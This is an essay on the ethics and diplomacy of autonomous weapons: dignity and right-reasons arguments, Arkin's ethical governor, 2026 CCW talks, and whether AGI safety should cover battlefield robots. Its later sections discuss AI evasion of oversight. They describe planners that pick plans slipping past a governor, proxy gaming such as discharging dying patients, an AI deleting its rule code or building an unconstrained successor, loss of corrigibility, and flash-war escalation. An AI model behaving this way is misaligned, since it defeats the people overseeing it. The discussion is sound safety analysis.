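The argument from dignity does not depend on anything going wrong. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that taking a life lawfully requires human judgment in much the same way as a fair trial does. A court could not hand its verdicts over to a computer just because the computer made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar case in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over human life and death. Put together, their argument is as follows:

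1. Before killing a person, somebody must consider that person as a human being and judge that there is sufficient reason to kill.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot do this, because it only matches sensor data to a target profile.
3. The people who programmed and launched the weapon did not do it either, because they did not know whom it would kill.
4. Therefore, the weapon denies its victims something they are owed, even when it attacks lawfully and accurately.

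This claim covers soldiers as well as civilians, which makes it much stronger than anything in the laws of war. Heyns also thought that if such killing is inherently wrong, no amount of technical competence could justify it.

But a lot of ordinary warfare fails the same test. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away does not consider anyone in particular, and neither does the officer who orders a missile strike on a barracks. Asaro and Heyns could answer that somebody at least chose that place at that moment, but somebody also chose to send the robot into a kill zone. The cases differ in how much time and distance separate the human decision from the death. This seems to me a matter of degree, and it supports limits on how long and how far an autonomous weapon may roam better than it supports an absolute ban.

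Soldiers don't always meet the standard either. A frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint who fires at a car because it didn't slow down has not weighed anybody's humanity, and a soldier who kills out of hatred has done something worse. Defenders of the argument can reply that the soldier could at least have held back. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled declining to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and a robot ordered to attack enemy soldiers in that trench would have had no reason to spare him.

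A world without such moments would be a bit worse, but it is hard to say how much, since human discretion also produces massacres. Suppose human crews would kill ten civilians in some campaign and robots would kill six. Someone who relies on dignity alone has to accept four more deaths so that a person can make the decision. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in 2019 that campaigners should not rest their case on dignity alone, partly because many objections based on dignity also apply to other weapons.

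### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser state the same unease more precisely in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first argue that nobody can write moral judgment down as a list of rules, so a robot could not reproduce it. They also think something would be missing even if a robot somehow reached all the same verdicts as a good soldier.

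Their example is a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country goes to war, justly, against a state where such people live, and he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet he does it because he enjoys killing them. Most people would find this disturbing, although each of his shots is one that a decent soldier might also have fired. The argument is:

1. A killing is morally deficient in at least one respect if the killer does not act for the right reasons.
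2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Therefore, a killing by an autonomous weapon is always morally deficient in at least one respect, even if a good soldier would have fired the same shot.

The conclusion is modest, since a deficiency in one respect might be worth accepting if it saved enough lives.

An obvious reply is that people under attack don't care about motives. The driver of a taxi beside an enemy convoy wants the bomb to miss, whatever the reasons of whoever released it. People do care about motives afterwards. Families react differently to a murder than to an accident, and they often want an explanation as much as they want money. But they mostly resent malice or indifference, and a robot has no malice. It acts for no reason at all, unlike the racist in the example, who acts for a bad one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe a closer match, a sociopathic soldier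 who is unmoved by moral considerations, though many people would still rather face him than the racist.

It also matters whose reasons count. A commander who sends a robot to stop an attack on a town has a moral reason, and the robot is the means. Purves and his co-authors would say that the robot makes a further decision of its own about whom to kill. This is convincing for a machine that exercises something like judgment, but less so for Arkin's governor, which applies prohibitions that people wrote for moral reasons. The two halves of Purves's paper therefore conflict somewhat, because a robot that follows rules more strictly may judge worse but takes over less of a decision that somebody else ought to make for the right reasons.

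### Cheaper wars

Heyns shared Lin, Bekey and Abney's worry that robots would make governments readier to start wars. Governments are restrained partly because voters object to casualties, and an army of robots would weaken that restraint. This could cancel out the gains Arkin hopes for. If robots reduced civilian deaths per war by 30 percent but led to 50 percent more wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Arkin's governor can't prevent the additional wars because it only evaluates individual shots.

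The standard reply is that the same is true of anything that protects soldiers, including body armour and field hospitals, and nobody wants to ban those. Piloted drones have already taken their operators out of danger, so removing the pilot adds little protection. Some wars are also worth fighting, and a government that could intervene more easily might stop a genocide that it would otherwise watch. These are fair points, but trained drone pilots are scarce. Autonomous weapons would remove that limit, so a government could fight on a larger scale without recruiting anyone. Whether this would cause more wars is an empirical question, and the percentages above are only an illustration. Better evidence could do more to settle this objection than any other in this section.

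### Arkin's alternative to a ban

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until the technology could meet international standards, with a review of the evidence, but opposed a permanent ban. He argued that if robots could eventually save civilians, some of those civilians would die because of a ban. He welcomed the call in Heyns's report for national moratoria on testing, producing and using such weapons until states had agreed on a framework.

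In 2019 he and several other researchers proposed a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. The group included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent supporter of a ban.

A moratorium is a sensible answer to doubts about reliability. It would not satisfy someone who accepts the arguments from dignity or moral reasons, because no test result could show that a machine had become the right kind of thing to decide to kill. A moratorium as broad as the one Heyns proposed would also stop armies from collecting much of the performance evidence that a review needs.

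### What people think

Philosophers who oppose autonomous weapons often appeal to a widespread moral aversion to them. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how far that aversion extends. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

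| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Fully autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

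In every country, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But the United Kingdom was the only one of the nine countries where the average respondent rejected this system, rating it 3.89, just below the midpoint of 4 on the 1-to-7 scale. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5.)

People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more overall support for the six uses, compared with 0.17 for hawkishness, or readiness to use military force. Jungherr and colleagues also measured opposition in principle, using statements such as one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relationship with overall support (−0.01).

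Opposition in principle did matter for the autonomous lethal system. In a follow-up analysis that was not preregistered, it had a standardised coefficient of −0.17 for that item, compared with 0.74 for perceived benefits. (Standardising puts both measures on a common scale.) Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own army should have the technology because it is dangerous, but the survey can't establish that.

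The survey item on lethal autonomous weapons describes a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of wars fought with them. The questions about opposition covered only principle, not whether respondents would accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, which is the choice Arkin puts to his critics.

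Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 94 percent of British respondents in one survey wanted an international treaty to control AI weapons. The survey was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. The result is consistent with polls that seem more permissive, because someone can find a defensive robot acceptable and still want rules for it.

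### The treaty talks up to September 2026

States have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they instructed the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). They deliberately left open whether the instrument would be binding.

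The group took three years to produce its final report. A 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, provisionally described lethal autonomous weapons in terms close to the usual definition. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. By then, more than 70 states supported using the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had joined a statement to that effect.

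According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the September text calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also states that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine. Sparrow would agree, since that is one of his premises. But he denies that there is always a person whom it would be fair to blame instead, and the text does not identify one.

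The ICRC complained that the group had merely reaffirmed general principles and had agreed to neither of the two bans it wants.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to start negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, recorded 156 votes in favour of the previous year's resolution. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolution could not force the CCW to act.

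The members then met in Geneva from November 16 for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to consider very different proposals. The table is based on 日本時事新聞, which compared the working papers with the final document.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
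| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its claim about civilians is close to Arkin's, but unlike Arkin, it did not call for a moratorium. Jurist reports that Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

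Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and the members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate narrowed during the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold clearly sides with the pro-treaty states, but the final document confirms his account of the wording.

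Under the adopted decision, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. The members did not decide whether the instrument should be binding, and the experts are to make a recommendation on that in their 2028 report. The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

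In October, 163 states voted to negotiate an instrument whose legal status was unspecified, so the vote overstates support for a binding treaty. A better figure is probably the 98 in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. However, that is a campaign's count rather than a vote, and Jurist describes it as including states that were merely open to negotiating.

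The experts must also adopt their 2028 report by consensus, which gives the United States and Russia another chance to block a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so without American or Russian consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

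## The case for leaving battlefield ethics out of AGI safety

The negotiators in Geneva are arguing about weapons that armies already use, while AGI safety researchers worry about systems with much broader abilities. Several of these researchers have concluded, most explicitly in a footnote, that work like Arkin's deals with a different and easier problem.

### What the footnote excludes

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for keeping AGI from causing a catastrophe, meaning worldwide damage with at least ten million deaths. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They say in a footnote that they cite machine ethics only where it seemed relevant, and that they "left out most discussions of military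 machine ethics" because this work focuses on "the constrained special case" of making systems safe for the battlefield.

This is a rule for choosing literature, and it doesn't imply that armed robots are harmless. Elsewhere in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people, citing an anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise in 2007. They even cite Arkin's 2009 book when they note that narrow AI is starting to need ethical guidelines.

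The survey also says that AGI could give its owners overwhelming military power and help them develop advanced weapons and plan operations. It sets these deliberate uses aside as a different kind of danger, because its subject is AGI that causes harm its owners did not intend. It leaves out Arkin's robots because they are narrow AI.

The exclusion relies on a sharp division between narrow AI and AGI. In another footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy write that they use this division "merely for the sake of simplicity" and don't assume that the real difference is so clean. A general-purpose model doesn't clearly fit either category. That is a problem for anyone who applies the exclusion today, but it doesn't show that the exclusion was wrong for the robots Arkin had in mind.

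A solution to a special case may depend on conditions that don't hold in general. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) had already made this point about machine ethics as a whole in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*. The field typically assumed machines less capable than people, which engineers would improve step by step within a human society. The three researchers thought these assumptions suited the near future well and greatly simplified the problem, but need not hold for machines at or above human level.

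### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose engineers take the ethical governor off a drone and fit it to an AI system that runs a country's hospitals. The system controls budgets, staffing, purchases and waiting lists, and the government has told it to reduce deaths in hospital.

Arkin could start from treaties and customs that states had developed over more than a century, but the engineers have no treaty listing everything people want from a hospital. The system could meet its target by sending dying patients home, where their deaths wouldn't count. If the engineers prohibited that, it could stop admitting patients with poor chances. They could prohibit that too, but each new rule only covers a trick somebody has already thought of.

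Sotala and Yampolskiy call the underlying difficulty the complexity of value, meaning that people care about far more things than any simple moral theory includes. Leaving out one value might spoil the result. They repeat Yudkowsky's example of an AGI that has most human values but doesn't value novelty, and so fills the solar system with minds that have the same excellent experience over and over.

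Asking people for the full list wouldn't necessarily help. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man a photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the one he had rejected. Very few men noticed. The others readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, for instance by citing the woman's smile when the one they had chosen looked solemn.

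But the laws of war also leave a lot unwritten. They contain no formula for excessive harm, so Arkin's group had to invent a table for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves quote the economist James Miller's remark that legislators can't anticipate every contingency, so judges have to interpret laws with common sense. This applies to the Geneva Conventions as much as to a hospital's rules. The difference is large but one of degree, because Arkin had to fill some gaps in an agreed text, while the hospital engineers have no text to begin with.

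The next assumption is that the robot's only dangerous output is firing its weapon. Every shot has to pass through the permitter. The hospital system, by contrast, could do harm with an email, a purchase order or a change to the night roster, so the governor would have to check everything it did.

Checking each action separately still wouldn't be enough. Suppose the system moves the maintenance crew to another site, postpones a test of the backup generator and books a full list of operations for a night when the power company plans repairs. An inspector might reasonably approve each decision, yet together they could kill several patients. Arkin's formal condition applies to one response at a time, but the hospital system's engineers would need to define the forbidden set over whole plans. With 100 possible actions and ten steps per plan, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible plans, and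 no one could inspect more than a tiny fraction of them.

The governor can also fall back on not shooting whenever it is in doubt. That may endanger soldiers who were relying on the drone, but it is usually the safer error. A hospital system that did nothing whenever it was unsure, however, would leave patients without medicine. Muehlhauser and Helm make a similar point about a rule never to harm humans, which gives no guidance when every option, including inaction, harms somebody.

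A drone can do some damage without firing, for instance by sending an artillery battery the wrong location, and the permitter would not stop that. Still, the permitter's designers could probably list most of the ways a drone's messages lead to deaths, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing the same for the hospital system.

The controller in Arkin's simulations made no attempt to get its proposals past the governor. A capable planner would take the governor into account. Suppose the government forbids the hospital system to refuse anyone an operation because of age. The system can't turn down an 85-year-old woman, but it can request another scan, refer her to a hospital 200 miles away and give her a date in 18 months. Every step is permitted, but she doesn't get her operation in time. A system that searches the permitted plans for the one with the best score can produce this result without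 any bias against old people.

Suppose a governor wrongly permits one harmful plan in 1,000. If the controller proposes harmful plans without regard to the governor, about 999 out of 1,000 are blocked. But a planner that can predict the governor's decisions could consider 10,000 harmful variations, expect to find about ten that would pass, and propose only those. The governor's error rate across all harmful plans would be unchanged, but the proposals it received would be selected for its mistakes.

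Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an experiment with something very like a governor. A learning program of the period could make around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. William Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on human judgments to recognise dangerous actions and override them. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings, but only a significant fraction in more complex ones. This suggests that a checker that works well in a constrained domain can become unreliable even before the system it checks is especially clever, though the experiment didn't test a planner that sets out to evade the checker.

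A program doesn't need great intelligence to get round its designers' intentions either. Everitt and his colleagues mention a boat-racing program that learned to go in circles and crash into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its scoring was slightly wrong. In a milder case, the software in Arkin's convoy simulation selected a bomb that satisfied every rule but endangered the people in the taxi. The drone's search was small enough for people to examine afterwards, but they couldn't do the same for a planner that considered millions of options.

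The last change is to make the error irreversible for everyone. A wrong shot is already irreversible for the people it kills, but the army can ground its drones, find the faulty rule and correct it. If the governor failed once in 1,000 decisions, the army would expect about one unlawful attack per 1,000 decisions. That would be terrible, but the army could learn from each one. If a single failure meant a permanent loss of control, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely would be about 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming independent failures.

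Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways people might lose the ability to correct an AGI. It could happen gradually, as people handed over more and more decisions until replacing the AGI became impractical. In the hospital example, the staff might eventually no longer know how to run the wards without it. It could also happen suddenly, if AGIs rapidly improved their own software or copied themselves onto many computers. Everitt and his co-authors add that a system could create other programs to help it, which might keep running after people shut down the original. Much of AGI safety research is therefore about corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

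The case for separation depends mostly on this last change. As long as people can recover from mistakes, they can add missing rules, discover new dangerous outputs and close loopholes. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that if AGI arrived slowly enough, researchers might solve its moral problems gradually, without starting from a complete theory of ethics. They call this "incremental machine ethics", and it would closely resemble Arkin's work. They aren't sure that a slow arrival would be safer overall, though, because many competing AGIs might then appear, and those least constrained by human values could outcompete the others.

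### Why rules might not restrain a very capable machine

Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against rule-based ethics with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that obeys orders too literally. In one story, a golem told to polish a dish polishes it until it is as thin as paper.

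The genie is enormously powerful and completely literal, as they expect a very advanced AI to be. If you asked it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each endlessly replaying the most pleasant experience available. If you asked it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. The thought experiment also assumes that you couldn't correct the instruction afterwards.

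Muehlhauser and Helm think that adding a rule, such as one against harming humans, fails whether the rule is outside the machine's goals or part of them. If it is outside the goals, it is an obstacle to them, so the machine has a reason to delete the relevant code or build a second machine without the rule. If it is part of the goals, the designers have to define exactly what counts as harm and who counts as human, which returns them to the problem of writing down human values.

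Arkin's governor is a clear example of a rule outside the goals, since engineers could add it to an existing controller. Ethical behavioral control, the restraint he wanted inside the controller, is closer to the second kind. The dilemma therefore covers both layers of his design, but only for machines with a certain amount of foresight. A drone that classifies vehicles and picks a target makes no plans about its own source code, so it would not try to delete the governor.

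Literalness also seems less plausible than it did in 2012. Current language models can usually infer what people mean by a loosely worded request, and would infer that someone who asks for less suffering doesn't want to die. But a machine can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. Yampolskiy and Fox make this distinction in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* when they discuss a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine could pass by predicting people's answers to moral questions without being inclined to act on them.

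Muehlhauser and Helm use a military story to show a problem with teaching a machine morality from examples. The army supposedly trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It worked on the original pictures but failed on new ones, because the tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may well be a legend, as nobody seems to have found a record of the experiment, but networks do make this type of mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that an AI's goals must be explicit to be safe. These critics of machine ethics agree here with Arkin's group, which kept neural networks out of the ethical components of its battlefield governor for a similar reason.

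Yampolskiy and Fox are harsher about machine ethics generally. They complain that most papers argue over which traditional school of ethics to install in a machine, and that the field considers only machines of roughly human intelligence or below. They think no set of rules can cover every situation and that simple constraints "have no value" against an AI intelligent enough to bypass them. They also doubt that such an AI would have the usual reasons to obey laws. People obey partly because they fear punishment and partly because they benefit from cooperation, but an AI much more powerful than any state would not need to fear punishment or depend on cooperation.

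This last argument applies especially to the laws of war. Armies comply with those laws partly because they fear retaliation against their own prisoners and trials for their officers. Arkin's robot does not need such incentives because it is designed to follow the rules. A superhuman AI that had gained control over its own design would have neither built-in obedience nor fear of a court.

Yet Yampolskiy and Fox allow that human-like morality and ordinary laws may be enough at an early stage, when AI is close to human level and perhaps built somewhat like a human mind. They expect this stage to be short because they think a machine at human level would soon become superhuman. Someone who expects a long period of roughly human-level AI has much less reason to skip the rule-based work.

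They instead want "AI safety engineering", which would aim to build machines that provably keep human-friendly values even as they improve themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm favour giving an AI the values that people would hold after learning more and thinking harder about what they want. Both proposals are much more ambitious than the governor but also much less developed. Muehlhauser and Helm, for example, leave open whose values designers should use and how to work out what those people would want on reflection.

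As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox suggest confining an AI and letting it answer only "safe questions". In their example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer and needs three years to test each one. The AI may only say which to test first. If the answer is wrong, the cure arrives three years late, but such a short answer can hardly contain a hidden plan for escape. The restriction makes a general system safer by leaving it very few possible outputs, and the governor is workable on a drone for much the same reason. Yampolskiy and Fox don't expect confinement to hold a superintelligence indefinitely, and they have similar doubts about almost any outside constraint.

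### Arkin at the first AGI conference

The two fields were once closer. Arkin's paper on the formal part of his design is one of 32 full-length papers in the proceedings of the Memphis conference, AGI-08. The schedule lists his talk first in the session "Architecture of AGI Systems". He also joined that session's panel with John Laird, who presented an extension of the Soar cognitive architecture, and John Pollock, who presented an architecture for generally intelligent agents.

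Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", his argument about self-preservation and resources, at the same conference, on March 3, 2008 according to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The organisers had set up a separate workshop after the main conference for the social, ethical and "futurological" implications of AGI. His paper is among the workshop papers in the proceedings, along with one on the ethical development of AGI and another called "The Artilect War". The paper on controlling an armed robot was in the engineering programme, separate from Omohundro's paper on the dangers of AGI.

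This is a counterexample to the idea that battlefield ethics has nothing to do with AGI, but a fairly weak one. Many of the papers at the conference were about combining planning, perception and quick reactions in one system, so Arkin's paper would have fitted in whether or not his governor could restrain an AGI. The people who wanted to build AGI also overlapped only partly with those who feared it. Sotala and Yampolskiy clearly knew the volume, since they cite at least two papers from it besides Omohundro's, but for military machine ethics they cite Arkin's later book.

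Arkin would probably have objected to the label "special case". He told Weng in the Robohub interview that "the whole point of the architecture" was to make it general instead of designing it for one set of circumstances. Arkin and colleagues also argued that robots need moral standards far beyond war, including when they care for the elderly or work as nannies. But this claim is about using the same software in several constrained domains. A robot nanny needs different rules from a drone, and those rules may be harder to write, but unlike an AGI, it can't search for ways around them.

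### How safety reports define their scope today

In their 2018 review of the field, Everitt and colleagues compared research agendas from several organisations. The OpenAI and DeepMind agendas listed technical problems such as side effects, safe exploration and badly specified rewards. Only the agenda of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty on AI weapons, was broad enough to include the military consequences of AGI. Everitt and colleagues added that many of the other organisations evidently cared about such consequences but hadn't made them part of their technical research.

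The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote with the support of 30 countries, explicitly excludes lethal autonomous weapons. It gives them as an example of narrow AI and describes them as a topic "covered in other fora". It covers general-purpose AI instead because this was advancing fastest and its risks were less well understood. It also acknowledges that narrow AI can be highly relevant to safety, and uses evidence from narrow systems elsewhere.

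The second reason would hold even if the weapons were not narrow, and the CCW is not the only other forum. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, at the UN and at a series of summits on its responsible use. But diplomats at these meetings negotiate rules for states and are unlikely to work out how to test whether a planner can evade its governor. Leaving the subject to them could mean that the technical side gets less attention than either diplomats or AGI safety researchers assume.

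The first reason fits the report's definitions less well, because a general-purpose model that engineers adapt for a narrower set of tasks still counts as general-purpose AI under them. A weapon built on such a model would therefore use technology that the report covers, even though the weapon is outside the report's scope as a topic.

A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope further, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI. Its statement of scope doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and none of its chapters on risk is about them. It does have chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but these are about people using a general model to attack a computer network or make a pathogen, not about an army letting a machine choose targets.

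Politics may also have influenced the report's scope. The IISD, a research institute that reports on international negotiations, writes that a panel with members from governments and international organisations helps shape the scope, but Bengio and colleagues describe the panel as giving only technical feedback and say that the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments already arguing over a weapons treaty in Geneva might understandably have preferred not to repeat the argument in a scientific report, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

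The separation also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose more than 100 contributors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It covers general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems. This can't be due to ignorance, because the steering committee includes Stuart Russell, who has long supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They evidently think the two subjects can have separate agendas even when the same people care about both.

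The contributors do recommend safeguards for AI agents, systems that can act with little supervision, including ways for people to interrupt an agent, trace its actions to an identifiable source and monitor it while it runs. Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor were early attempts at much the same things for one type of robot. The engineering problems of the two fields now overlap more than their research agendas do, though Arkin's solutions may not work for a general agent, which can act in far more ways than a drone can.

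The most recent of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), appeared in November. Its definition of frontier AI includes agents and robots built on the most capable models. It acknowledges that military uses carry serious risks and calls their governance "an important part of AI safety governance", but excludes those uses because they are not its research focus. Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, excluded battlefield ethics because they considered the robots too narrow to be relevant.

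## The case for studying battlefield robots and general AI together

Most people who favor studying battlefield robots and general AI together accept that Arkin's governor could not restrain an AGI. Most of their reasons for combining the subjects concern states and researchers more than software. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who co-edited the proceedings of the Memphis conference, was unusual in trying to show a connection between the machines themselves.

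### Goertzel and the fighter pilot

*Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots* (Goertzel, 2009) describes a 2009 talk on AI ethics that Goertzel gave to an audience that was about half military officers in uniform. In the talk, he matched kinds of ethics to kinds of memory. People know some moral rules much as they know facts. He called this declarative ethics, and it is the only kind Arkin's governor has. People also draw on past experience (episodic ethics) and on practised skills. Goertzel thought a machine would need all of these, as well as empathy, and that a well-built one would eventually behave better than people do.

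A fighter pilot told Goertzel that pilots have to memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight, and that the rules change often for political reasons. Nobody can recall them all in the air, so pilots rely a lot on intuition. The pilot concluded that an AI couldn't make the right choices. Goertzel was less sure, because software could remember every rule and might one day have experienced judgment too. But he had seen the same problem in a military simulation he once worked on. Its simulated soldiers followed doctrine, so they didn't act much like real soldiers, who departed from it when the situation called for that.

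A robot with this kind of judgment might handle hard cases better, but officers couldn't review its reasoning before a mission the way they can read Arkin's rules. It might also understand everything the pilot understands and still have a different aim, as Yampolskiy and Fox warned. Goertzel therefore connects the two subjects by making the armed robot more like an AGI, with an AGI's problems. He had no "great gut feeling" about superintelligent battlebots and hoped that benevolent AGI would arrive before smart battlebots became widespread.

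### How competition could put machines in charge

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call autonomous weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophe. They are less worried about the weapons themselves than about what armies might do to keep up with each other. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can analyse a battlefield faster than people can, so an army that uses it can act sooner.
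2. Its enemies adopt AI too, and the fighting speeds up until people can't follow it well enough to make good decisions.
3. Commanders who insist on approving everything are now too slow, so they hand over more decisions, eventually including decisions to retaliate.
4. They know this is dangerous, but they don't trust the enemy to hold back.
5. One day a system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates. The enemy's systems respond, and the war escalates before anyone can find the fault.

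They call the result a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. Bombed cities would not recover as quickly as share prices did. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of American missiles, judged it to be a false alarm and did not pass it on, whereas an automatic system might have launched missiles in response.

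In the fourth and most surprising step, leaders knowingly risk everyone's lives. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they automate, and a 99 percent chance of losing the war if they don't. A leader might accept that gamble if extinction seemed less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9).

The enemy has the same choice, however. Suppose that two armies are evenly matched if they choose alike, that an army that automates alone wins 99 percent of the time, and that each automated army adds an independent 10 percent chance of extinction. If a leader counts defeat as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 3, the expected losses are:

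| | The enemy holds back | The enemy automates |
|---|---|---|
| This army holds back | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| This army automates | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Each leader does better by automating, whatever the other does, yet when both automate, each has a loss of 0.98 instead of 0.50. This result depends heavily on setting the loss from extinction at 3. If a leader counts extinction as more than about 5.4 times as bad as defeat, holding back is better even when the enemy automates. So the race occurs only if leaders underestimate the risk or consider defeat almost as bad as the end of humanity, neither of which seems far-fetched in wartime.

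Later work adds that caution may be self-defeating. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), only those willing to compromise on safety stay in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country's racing affects how likely its adversary is to race. It also warns that aligning AGI with its makers' intentions would remove only one of several catastrophic risks.

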